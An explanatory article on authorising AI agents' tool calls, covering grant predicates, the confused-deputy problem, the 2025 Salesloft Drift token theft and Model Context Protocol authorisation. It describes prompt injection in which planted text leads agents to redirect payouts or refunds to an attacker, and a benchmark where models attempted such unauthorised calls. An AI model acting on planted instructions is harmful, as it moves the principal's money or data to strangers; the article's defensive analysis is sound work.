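# Capability-based authorisation for AI agents: identity, scope, expiry, revocation and empty grant predicates

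## What has to be checked before an agent acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text, and the software treats some of that text as tool calls, which are structured requests to run operations outside the model, such as making a payment, writing a file or querying a database. Authorisation is the decision whether to allow a particular request. In capability-based authorisation, the program that decides checks for a permission that names the requested operation and resource, and refuses the request if it finds none.

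Capability-based authorisation comes from operating-system research of the 1960s and now has a new use in AI agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 primary sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. They also find few documented deployments that can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

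### From the model to the outside service

A support agent that can issue refunds has a set of tools, each with a definition that gives its name, a description and a list of its arguments. The host program, which runs the model and holds the credentials for outside services, places these definitions in the model's input together with the customer's message. The model then emits a call, such as `refund(order=1042, amount=30)`. The call has no effect outside the host until the host parses it, finds the function with that name and sends a request to the payment service using a stored credential. The service moves the money and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's input.

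The enforcement point belongs between parsing a proposed call and sending it to the service. It is a program outside the model that checks each call against the permissions on record, then passes it on or refuses it. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking at this point because the check applies to every attempt, whereas a broad credential issued at start-up allows in advance everything it gives access to.

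In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let the developer choose which tools the model can use, but none of them, by default, checks a call's argument values against a policy before running the tool. To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output in advance as a call that redirects a merchant's payouts to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The account number is well formed, so LangChain's normal dispatch ran the tool and changed the account in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, an enforcement point that Mellafe Zuvic designed, blocked the same call because the operator's list of permitted accounts contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

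Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" to mean choosing which tools the model can see, which has little to do with capabilities in the older sense explained below. Showing the model a refund tool does not authorise any particular refund.

The check has to sit outside the model because the model's output depends on everything it reads. A customer's email, a web page or the result of an earlier tool call enters the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction in that text ("send the refund to this account instead"), and the model may act on it. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, and current defences try to add one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt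 injection risks* reports that the NCSC also thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, unlike SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into database queries.

Models vary widely in how often planted text leads them to attempt a forbidden action. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion benchmark of 27 models in which the planted text presents the forbidden action as a step that the user's task requires. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind the author expects in high-volume services, attempted the unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%. These are attempts in a sandbox, on one independent researcher's own benchmark, and the comparison between the groups has no confidence interval. The exact rate matters little for where the check should go, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which made no unauthorised attempt on this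 benchmark, may make one under an attack that the benchmark lacks.

The limits need the same protection as the check that enforces them, so permitted accounts and ceilings have to come from a source that the model cannot influence and stay fixed during the conversation. Mellafe Zuvic argues that it is circular to enforce limits the model has inferred from the task, because the text that corrupts the call can also corrupt the limit. Surapani and colleagues take the same position, treating the model's output as an input to authorisation and never as the decision.

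An early version of ScopeGate accepted a request whose amount was the special value "not a number", despite its limit on money. A check that refuses only amounts greater than the limit accepts this value because the comparison returns false. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit, and it treats any error as a refusal. In the author's tests, it let through none of 48 bypass attempts and none of 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal.

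### Access lists, capabilities and the lost billing file

Operating systems had to control which programs could access which files long before language models existed, and most used access lists. Permissions can be shown in a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in each cell. An access list is one column, which belongs to the file and names the users who may read or write it. A capability list is one row, which belongs to a user or program and has an entry for each resource that user or program can access.

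Under an access list, a program refers to a file by a name, which anyone can write down, and the system separately looks up whether the program may use the file. A capability, in the form that Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) defend in *Capability Myths Demolished*, both identifies the resource and carries the permission to use it. They therefore reject the view that access lists and capabilities hold the same information in a different order.

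Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, each computation runs with a "list of capabilities", and each entry points to one object and specifies what the computation may do with it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, earlier machines had similar addressing structures but didn't use the name.

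An incident in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* shows the difference in practice. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy changed some inessential details. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The staff then added code that collected statistics on the use of language features and wrote them to another file, (SYSX)STAT. The compiler needed permission to write in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

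That directory also contained (SYSX)BILL, the billing records. A user learned the name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file name in SYSX, but a user with legitimate access to that directory might want output there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the name BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. The staff did add a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own permission or the user's. That would have stopped this incident, but some applications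 soon needed more than two sources of permission, and some permissions had nothing to do with files.

He argues that the compiler worked with authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and could not keep them apart. With capabilities, the compiler holds one for STAT, and the user passes it another for the output file. A user who may not write to BILL cannot pass the compiler a capability for that file.

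Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix `open()` function. The calling program supplies a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Without ambient authority, a program can avoid confusion, but is not guaranteed to. A program that holds many credentials and tries each one until the call succeeds can be tricked in the same way as the compiler.

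An agent that runs under its user's account is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the account, so it may do anything in the payment system that the user may do, but the order numbers and payees in its requests come partly from text that strangers wrote. When planted text leads the agent to request a refund to an attacker's account, the payment service receives a valid login and a well-formed request, much as Tymshare's operating system received a valid licence and a file name. This is why the NCSC describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

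Giving the agent its own account does not solve this problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it relies on its own permission when it should have checked the user's, even though every login was correct.

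### The refund grant

Suppose Dana, who manages customer support at a shop, lets agent A refund up to 50 euros on order 1042 until 15:00. Dana is the principal, the person on whose authority the agent acts. The grant is the record of her permission, and the issuer is the program that creates and stores grants on her instruction. This grant has a holder (agent A), a scope (refunds of at most 50 euros on order 1042) and an expiry (15:00). The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), an unratified working-group draft, identifies much the same fields across the specifications it surveys: agent, principal, resource, actions, further conditions, and a record of any earlier delegations.

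The grant predicate is the true-or-false condition that a request must meet to count as authorised. For a request *r* that arrives at time *t*, it reads as follows. There is a grant *g* in the issuer's record such that

- *g* is authentic, meaning that the issuer created it on the principal's instruction and nobody has altered it;
- *g* names the authenticated caller of *r* as its holder;
- *g* covers the operation in *r* and its arguments;
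- *t* is earlier than the expiry of *g*;
- the issuer has not revoked *g* by time *t*.

In symbols:

authorised(*r*, *t*) ⇔ ∃ *g* ∈ Record: authentic(*g*) ∧ holder(*g*) = caller(*r*) ∧ covers(*g*, *r*) ∧ *t* < expiry(*g*) ∧ ¬revoked(*g*, *t*)

A single grant must meet all five conditions. If agent A also had an expired grant for 500 euros, it could not combine the old grant's ceiling with the new grant's expiry.

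Apart from the authenticity of the grant itself, the predicate has four parts: identity, scope, expiry and revocation. The table shows one allowed request and, for each part, a request that fails on that part alone. Each row is a separate case in which the record contains only Dana's grant, which is authentic and unaltered.

| Caller | Refund requested on order 1042 | Time | Circumstance | Result |
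|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 euros | 14:20 | Grant in force | Allowed |
| Agent B | 30 euros | 14:20 | Grant in force | Refused: identity |
| Agent A | 80 euros | 14:20 | Grant in force | Refused: scope |
| Agent A | 30 euros | 15:10 | Dana never withdrew the grant | Refused: expiry |
| Agent A | 30 euros | 14:20 | Dana withdrew the grant at 14:10 | Refused: revocation |

If a programmer left out one of these conditions, exactly one of the four refused requests would be allowed. The other three would still be refused, so they would not reveal the omission.

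To check identity, scope and expiry, the enforcement point needs an authenticated caller, the grant and a clock. To check revocation, it also needs current information, because revocation depends on what Dana has done since the issuer wrote the grant. DIF's comparison finds that a grant can often be verified locally, but that every revocation mechanism it surveys relies on some party reaching the place that holds the current status.

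The predicate checks each request separately, so two refunds of 30 euros would both pass although they add up to more than 50. If Dana meant 50 euros as a total, the issuer must also keep a running sum or allow the grant a single use. Surapani and colleagues count bounds on such totals among the main unresolved gaps in the field. The predicate also doesn't distinguish a deserved refund from an undeserved one. If a false complaint leads agent A to refund 40 euros on order 1042 at 14:20, the request meets every condition, and the grant only limits what the complaint can obtain.

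Dana's permission is also unusually easy to write down. Surapani and colleagues give "triage these tickets" as an example of the more common kind of instruction, which states a goal but doesn't specify the operations, the recipients or when the permission ends. Someone has to decide these before a program can check them.

### Authentication and the dispute over identity

Authentication establishes who or what is calling, and authorisation determines whether that caller may do what it requests. Agent A is correctly authenticated, but its request for 80 euros still fails. Surapani and colleagues illustrate the distinction with common credentials. A login assertion identifies the user and a workload identity identifies the running program, but neither determines whether a refund is allowed. Even an OAuth access token, which lets one service act for a user at another, usually carries a permission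 as broad as "send email", without specifying the recipient or the task.

The second condition of the grant predicate is that the caller must be the holder named in the grant. The enforcement point authenticates the caller, for instance by requiring a signature made with a private key, and compares the caller's identity with the named holder. This check is called holder binding. Without it, the grant is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, so agent B's request succeeds even though the grant names another agent.

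Classical capability systems deliberately don't check the holder's identity. Holding a capability is enough to use it, so one program can give another exactly the access a job requires without an administrator registering the recipient first. An access list needs an up-to-date register of users or programs, which is hard to maintain when they come and go constantly, and some agents exist for only seconds. DIF adds that identity-based systems keep some ambient authority and so remain open to the confused-deputy problem. A ban on sharing capabilities would also be hard to enforce, because a holder can always forward another party's requests or share its key.

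DIF's draft otherwise favours capabilities, but it calls bearer tokens dangerous for agents for two reasons. First, a clever prompt may extract a credential from an agent, tokens tend to turn up in logs and in the text the model reads, and a thief can use a bearer token just as its rightful holder could. Second, punishment after the fact does not deter an agent, and an agent's own identifier can never stand for a responsible party, so its actions have to be traceable to the principal who gave it the task. DIF suggests keeping the key that proves the holder's identity outside the agent, in a more predictable component that uses it on the agent's behalf.

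Much of the disagreement depends on what the token physically is. In most of the classical systems that Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe, the operating system or language runtime keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, so a program cannot copy one into a message as if it were text. A bearer token that an agent sends across a network is a string of characters, and anyone who copies it has the permission. The classical argument for ignoring who holds a capability assumes protection against such copying, which a bearer token lacks.

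The absence of names caused a problem in the classical systems too. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, Miller, Donnelley and Karp concede that nobody had refuted one criticism of capabilities, that they cannot record whom to blame for an action. Their protocol, Horton, addresses this by placing a pair of intermediary programs on each connection. When Alice's program sends a request to Bob's, the intermediary on Bob's side logs Alice as responsible, and Bob can later shut that intermediary off to stop accepting her requests. The underlying capabilities do not change, so a system can name a responsible party without going back to access lists.

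Holder binding does not stop one agent from forwarding another's request. If agent A relays a refund request from agent B, the enforcement point authenticates A and allows the refund. The log then names A as the caller and, through the grant, Dana as the principal. This is a fair account of how B came to influence the action, but open delegation, in which A passes on a permission that names B, would leave a better record.

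### What a proof checker confirms

Some developers use machine-checked proofs as well as tests to verify their authorisation software. A test tries particular requests, while a proof can cover every request that fits the definitions. They define "request", "grant" and "authorised" in a formal language, then write a statement to prove, such as "every refund that the gate lets through is authorised". A program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions, the stated assumptions and the earlier steps. Unless the checker has a fault, it will catch any gap in the argument, including one that a human reader might overlook.

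An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions mean what their names suggest. The checker treats "authorised" only as a label, so the same proof would pass if the author replaced the word with "purple" throughout. If the author forgets expiry in both the definition of "authorised" and the gate, it remains true and provable that every refund let through is authorised, yet agent A collects its refund at 15:10, after its grant has expired. If every request met the definition, the statement would hold even for a gate that refuses nothing. The proof also does not cover the software that runs in the shop, unless the author has connected that software to the definitions by a further argument.

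So to know what such a theorem guarantees, a reader also has to read the definition of "authorised". The author can test that definition by stating each refused request in the table as a separate claim, for instance that agent A's refund at 15:10 is not authorised, and proving it in the same formal language. If the definition omits expiry, the claim about agent A is false and the proof fails.

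## The Salesloft Drift breach: stolen access tokens from a chat agent

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen access tokens to copy business records from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their other software. Salesloft, which sells Drift, stored the tokens for these connections. The tokens were genuine, so the services that received them carried out the attacker's requests.

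The attacker took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, and none of the companies involved has reported that anyone manipulated Drift's language model. A model immune to prompt injection would have made no difference. The outcome depended on what each token permitted and what the receiving services checked before accepting it.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and scopes

OAuth lets a person give one program access to their account at another service without giving it the password. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* uses the example of someone who lets Slack, a messaging program, read their Google calendar. Once the person approves, Google's authorisation server issues Slack an access token, a string that Slack sends with each request. The calendar service checks the token and returns the events. The Model Context Protocol for agent tools also builds on OAuth.

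Access tokens expire, so the authorisation server often also issues a refresh token to save the person from approving access again each time. The program sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, which returns a new access token. One approval can therefore give the program access for months. A thief who has the refresh token can renew access the same way, although some servers also require a secret that belongs to the program.

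The token's scope string lists the operations it permits, for instance `contacts.read cases.read`, and the service refuses any others. `cases.read` would permit reading every support case the account can see, for any customer and any purpose.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts without checking who sent them. Requests made with a token stolen from Drift therefore appear in the service's log as Drift's.

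A copied token is the same string as the original, so revoking one revokes the other. How soon the copy stops working depends on how the service checks tokens. If it checks with the authorisation server at every request, the next request fails. If it checks only a signature and an expiry time, the copy works until it expires, unless the service is also notified of revocations. Revoking a refresh token prevents renewal, but an access token obtained earlier may keep working. Revocation also doesn't recover data that the thief has already copied.

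### What happened in August 2025

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code, from March to June 2025, according to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained customers' OAuth tokens.

Other first-hand accounts supply the dates for August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of Google's threat intelligence group. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed log of the theft, drawn from its own records. Salesforce, whose customer-records system was the main target, announced its measures in its *Security Advisories*.

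| Date in 2025 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | First known use of stolen tokens against Salesforce customers | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | Attacker opens email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 12 August | Attacker enters Cloudflare's Salesforce records | Cloudflare |
| 17 August | Attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases | Cloudflare |
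| 18 August | Latest known use of the tokens against Salesforce customers | Larsen and colleagues |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Larsen and colleagues |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 27 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled the Drift connection | Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google reports that it has revoked the tokens for Drift's email integration | Larsen and colleagues |
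| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Salesloft |

Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) refers to "hundreds of organizations", as does Cloudflare. None of these accounts gives an exact number of companies that lost data.

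The tokens gave the attacker access to support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities in Salesforce. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker then searched the copied data for further credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. The attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases but not the attachments. Customers had sometimes pasted logs or keys into these cases, so access to them also exposed credentials for other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use.

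Other companies lost less. Palo Alto Networks reports that it lost mostly business contact details, internal sales account data and basic case data. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce records.

### Identity, scope, expiry and revocation in the Drift case

The stolen tokens were not bound to a holder. Salesloft told companies whose software connects to Drift that Drift's own traffic came only from a published set of network addresses, so any successful use of a Drift token from another address was suspect. Services could have refused requests from other addresses, but many accepted them.

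Okta, which sells identity software, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that somebody tried to use a stolen Drift token to reach its Salesforce records and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. This is the most direct evidence for any remedy, since the control was tested against a stolen token during the actual campaign, though it comes from Okta's own account. The restriction took considerable work, because Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed exit addresses. Okta also notes that many software providers don't offer such a restriction. Even where it is available, it checks only where a request comes from. The attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and a request from Drift's own servers might have passed.

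At Cloudflare, the stolen tokens gave enough access to list the types of record in the system and export the support cases in bulk. The reports by Google, Salesloft, Salesforce and Cloudflare do not give the tokens' scope strings. Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. That task does not seem to require access to every customer's past support correspondence, but Drift's reporting and email features may have needed more access. Cloudflare now recommends that companies give outside software the least access it needs and never connect it through an administrator's account.

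The email tokens gave narrower access. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attacker could open only the Google Workspace accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. At Elastic, this meant one mailbox.

The tokens' lifetimes are not public either. The attacker accessed Cloudflare's records on several days between 12 and 17 August, but not necessarily with the same access token. The Hacker News reports that the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, which could have been used to get new access tokens throughout that period.

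Salesloft was slow to detect the breach but quick to revoke access once it had. It detected the issue and revoked the Salesforce connections on the same day, according to its first notice, which Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates to 20 August. By then, twelve days had passed since the first known use of the stolen tokens and three since the export from Cloudflare.

Salesloft was slower to withdraw access elsewhere because it first believed that only Salesforce connections were affected. It extended the warning to all of Drift's connections on 27 August. On 28 August, nineteen days after the email tokens were used, Google reported that they had been revoked. Salesloft also replaced the client keys, the secrets that identify Drift to authorisation servers, which invalidated the remaining OAuth tokens. CPO Magazine reports that this happened by 3 September. Some customers had connected Drift with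 API keys, fixed strings that they obtained from each service outside OAuth, and had to revoke those keys themselves, one provider at a time.

The measures used to stop the attacker also stopped the legitimate agent. After the first revocation on 20 August, administrators had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce by hand, and Drift was offline for everyone from 5 to 16 September. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, but its summary doesn't describe what the attacker did in the sixteen days after the first revocation.

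CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered its GitHub account, and Mandiant's final summary in the Trust Center doesn't explain it either. Public accounts of the breach also don't establish when the attacker copied the tokens, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how old the tokens were when the attacker first used them.

### Whether safer tokens would have changed the outcome

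A **key-bound token** works only with a private key that the client holds. The client proves that it has the key when it requests the token, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. With every later request, the client sends a short proof signed with the private key. The service verifies the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint. Okta's products support one such method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), and Okta argues that it prevents the kind of token replay that was central to this attack.

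That holds if the attacker took only the tokens. But Mandiant found that the attacker also took secrets from environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. If Drift had kept its private key there, the attacker could have copied it and signed valid proofs from anywhere, despite key binding. A separate device or service that signs on request and never releases the key would prevent the copying. An attacker inside Drift's servers could still have requested signatures, but only until Salesloft shut them out.

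Key binding adds a signature to every request, and every service Drift connects to would have to support it. Someone must also store and replace the keys, which Deville counts as a new operational burden when agents are short-lived.

**Short lifetimes** would probably have helped less. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), a proposal for agent tokens, recommends a lifetime of 30 minutes for tokens that read internal data, and half the normal lifetime for tokens without key binding. The export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so even a 15-minute token would have lasted long enough. Short-lived access tokens would have expired if the attacker had waited several days to use them, but an attacker with refresh tokens could renew them.

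An agent that works unattended needs a way to renew its access, and whatever it uses to do so becomes worth stealing. Shorter token lifetimes also mean more requests to the authorisation server and more interruptions when that server is down. Deville points out that agents coordinating transactions across several identity providers need persistent tokens so that the system can recover from failures.

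**Token exchange** replaces one token with another for a particular purpose. An agent presents its token, and the authorisation server issues a new one that can name both the user and the agent acting for them. Cruz also requires the server to reduce the permission at each exchange, for example by removing an operation or shortening the lifetime.

Naming both parties would mainly have helped the investigation. Deville describes how several agents working under one employee's account look identical to an outside service, so revoking their shared token may stop all of them. Separate names would let a company find and stop the one at fault. The names would not have prevented the thefts, because an exchanged bearer token contains them and works for whoever presents it. Drift also often has no suitable user to name. A visitor who types into a website's chat window normally has no account in the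 company's Salesforce, so the token would have to name the company or the administrator who connected Drift.

The exchange requires another call to the authorisation server, which Cruz considers critical because anyone who takes it over can create arbitrary tokens. Putting people's names in tokens also spreads personal data, so Cruz recommends pseudonyms.

**Scopes limited to one task** would have reduced the loss even if the attacker had also stolen the key. If Drift's Salesforce token had only allowed it to create contact records, the attacker could have added false contacts but not read the support cases. The limit holds as long as Salesforce enforces it and the attacker cannot obtain a token with a broader scope. Of the four changes, this one depends least on how well Drift protected its secrets.

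It is also the hardest to specify in advance. Deville cites the engineer Nicola Gallo's example of an agent that books a rental car to match a flight, then has to cancel the car when the flight becomes unavailable. At the start, nobody knows which booking the agent will need to cancel, and permission to cancel any booking is too broad. Deville proposes that the rental service issue a new permission with the booking, valid only for cancelling that car. This requires the outside service to issue narrow permissions as the work proceeds. A chat product with many features would need many such permissions, or it would lose the features that depend on broad access.

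### The 2026 drafts for agent tokens

Several internet drafts from 2026 propose formats for tokens of this kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts such drafts as works in progress, and they expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. Cruz's AAP is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. It was last revised on 7 February 2026, and the IETF's tracker lists it as expired and archived in August.

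An AAP token contains separate entries for the agent, its task and its permitted actions. In Cruz's example, `agent-researcher-01` is assigned to research and draft an article. It may search one website, with at most 50 requests an hour, and create drafts in a publishing system. A request to publish fails because the token doesn't list that action. The service can also limit the size of responses, which could have stopped a large export from a system like Cloudflare's even where reading single records was allowed.

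The task entry is harder to enforce. Cruz requires the service to verify that each request is consistent with the task's declared purpose, but does not define "consistent". A program can compare an action with a list, but deciding whether a particular web search belongs to an article takes judgement.

AAP requires a revocation to take effect at every service within 60 seconds of the request. In the Drift case, those 60 seconds would have started only after somebody noticed the theft. Under AAP, tokens for high-risk writes should last five minutes, but services may tolerate a clock difference of up to five minutes, so such a token may work for ten minutes.

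The other individual draft goes further and uses one token for each action. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) starts with a root token that sets an agent's maximum permission. Each token derived from it can only keep or narrow that permission. The last is a transaction token, which should expire within seconds and requires proof that the caller holds a private key. It can include a digest, a short code computed from the tool's name, the arguments and the target. The enforcement point recomputes the digest from the actual call and refuses the call if the two differ. For a refund of 30 euros on order 1042, changing the amount or the order number would change the digest.

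Both programs must write the call in exactly the same form before computing the digest. Coetzee ranks a mismatch as the most likely serious risk because it could bypass the check entirely.

An SPT token can include a numbered position in a signed status list, which lets the issuer withdraw one agent's token without disconnecting every other agent. The enforcement point looks up that position in a stored copy of the list and refuses the request if the entry is revoked or suspended. Coetzee forbids downloading the list while a request waits. This avoids a delay, but a revoked token may work until a newer copy arrives. If the stored copy is missing or out of date, the enforcement point must refuse the request, so a failure to distribute the list can also stop legitimate agents.

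Revision 03 of SPT, dated July 2026, is due to expire on 20 January 2027. It corrects two substantive errors in the previous revision. One was confusing a published security guide with the separate work on Transaction Tokens. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that carry the identities of the user and the program through a chain of services within one trusted domain. An April draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds an "actor" field for the agent and a "principal" field for the person or system that started the work. Drift's connection to Salesforce ran between two companies, so tokens confined to one trusted domain would not have covered it.

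With SPT, an attacker could not have used a stolen transaction token for creating a contact to export Cloudflare's support cases. But an attacker who controlled the program that requests Drift's tokens might have declared the export as the intended action. Coetzee requires the issuer to grant no more than its policy permits for that program, so the request would fail only if the policy excluded exports. The draft states that it does not defend against an agent that carries out a harmful action it has permission for.

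## Tool servers under the Model Context Protocol: a grant check and what its removal breaks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A shop's payment team can run an MCP server that offers a refund tool, and any agent whose host program contains an MCP client can find and call it. The protocol standardises how the client and server communicate, but it leaves most of the decision about whether to allow a particular refund to the people who build and run those programs.

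### Discovery, messages and transport

In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions, which the host places in the model's input. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. Both requests use JSON-RPC, a text format in which each request has a method, parameters and a number that the reply repeats.

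The Model Context Protocol has two standard transports for these messages. With stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, often on another company's machine, and the client sends each message as a separate web request.

The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. It removed sessions and the opening handshake, so each request must now be self-contained (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to keep a shopping basket between calls returns a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model repeats in later calls.

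The Model Context Protocol's guidance for servers that authenticate their callers says "a handle is a name, not a capability". On every call, the server should check that the caller may use the basket the handle names. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, gives the same advice about shopping carts. If the server skips this check, any caller who knows the handle can use the basket, just as knowing the billing file's name was enough to use that file at Tymshare. On a server without authentication, the handle is unavoidably a bearer token, so the server should make it hard to guess and limit its lifetime.

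### What the authorisation specification requires

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), implementations that support authorisation over HTTP should follow the specification. Those that use stdio should not follow it, and should instead take their credentials from the environment. In standards of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason.

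A protected HTTP server refuses a request that has no token and replies with the address of a document that identifies the authorisation server. The reply should also list the scopes the client needs. Once the user approves, the client must send its OAuth access token with every later request.

The client must specify which MCP server a token is for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious calendar server therefore cannot use the tokens it receives at the payment server. This check doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen payment token at the payment server, because the token is still a bearer token.

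If a token lacks a scope a call needs, the server should refuse the call and list the missing scopes. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that combines these scopes with the ones it requested before. This spares the user from approving the same access twice, but the agent's permissions can grow over a long task. The specification has no step in which the client gives up scopes it no longer needs.

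### One refund request and the places to check it

Suppose Dana's shop offers refunds through an MCP server. Her grant still allows agent A to refund up to 50 euros on order 1042 until 15:00, but the agent's token has the scope `refunds:write`, which covers refunds in general. At 14:20, agent A asks for 80 euros. Without some required fields, the request looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
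Authorization: Bearer <access-token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund",
            "arguments": {"order": 1042, "amount": 80}}}
```

The token is genuine, current and meant for this server, and it has the right scope. The request is well formed. The token doesn't include order 1042 or a ceiling of 50 euros, so a server that checks only the token will pay.

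| Place | Possible check | What MCP requires |
|---|---|---|
| Server, when it lists its tools | Leave out tools that the token's scopes don't permit | Optional |
| Host, before it sends the call | Compare the call with Dana's grant, or ask a person | Recommends that a person can refuse the call |
| Gateway between client and server | Refuse tools that are not on a list | No check |
| Server, when the request arrives | Verify the token, its intended server and its scopes | Requires the first two if the server supports authorisation |
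| Server, before it runs the tool | Compare the order and amount with Dana's grant | "Proper access controls", without a definition |
| Payment provider | Check the server's own credential | Outside the protocol |

Only a program that has both the arguments and the grant can enforce Dana's limit. The host and the server both have the arguments, and the payment provider may have them too. But if the server uses its own credential with the provider, the provider cannot tell whose refund it is.

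A gateway can read the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header without opening the message. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server can also have the client copy selected arguments, such as the order number, into headers. A server that reads the message must reject it if the headers don't match its contents. Otherwise a gateway could approve a refund for order 1042 based on the header while the server refunded a different order.

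According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's system for agentic workflows uses several of these places. Its MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions performs the writes, and a gateway controls which tools the agent can see.

A stdio server normally has no token to inspect. The client starts it as a subprocess, so it usually has all the permissions of the user's account (ambient authority). Any narrower limit has to come from the host, the server's own code or operating system restrictions on the process.

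### A grant for each call

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, examines the checks that are still needed once the connection works. Liu built a runtime called HCP, which sits between the agent and its tools and compares calls with a stored set of grants. To pass, a call needs an active grant that matches it in four respects: the principal, the capability, the scopes and the resource. In the notation of the refund example:

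granted(*r*) ⇔ ∃ *g* ∈ Grants: active(*g*) ∧ principal(*g*) = principal(*r*) ∧ capability(*g*) = capability(*r*) ∧ scopes(*g*) ⊇ scopes(*r*) ∧ resource(*g*) matches resource(*r*)

"Capability" here means the identifier of an operation that a tool provider offers, such as sending a message outside the company. It does not mean an unforgeable token, as it did in older usage. The predicate has no separate condition for refund amounts, so the operator would have to write Dana's ceiling into the scope or the resource, or add a limit on argument values.

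The runtime has the tool provider convert each resource name to a single canonical form so that it can compare resources reliably. In one of Liu's test cases, Bob has a grant for a resource whose name begins much like that of Alice's private resource, and he requests hers. Without the conversion, a check that compared only the beginnings of the names might give him access.

In this design, an agent needs a grant even when its user owns the resource. If Alice owns a file, she may send it to anyone, but that doesn't mean she wants her agent to send it to a stranger. Planted text can lead the agent to do so, and an ownership check would allow it because the agent is acting for Alice. HCP refuses the call unless someone has granted the sending operation, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising the planted text as an attack.

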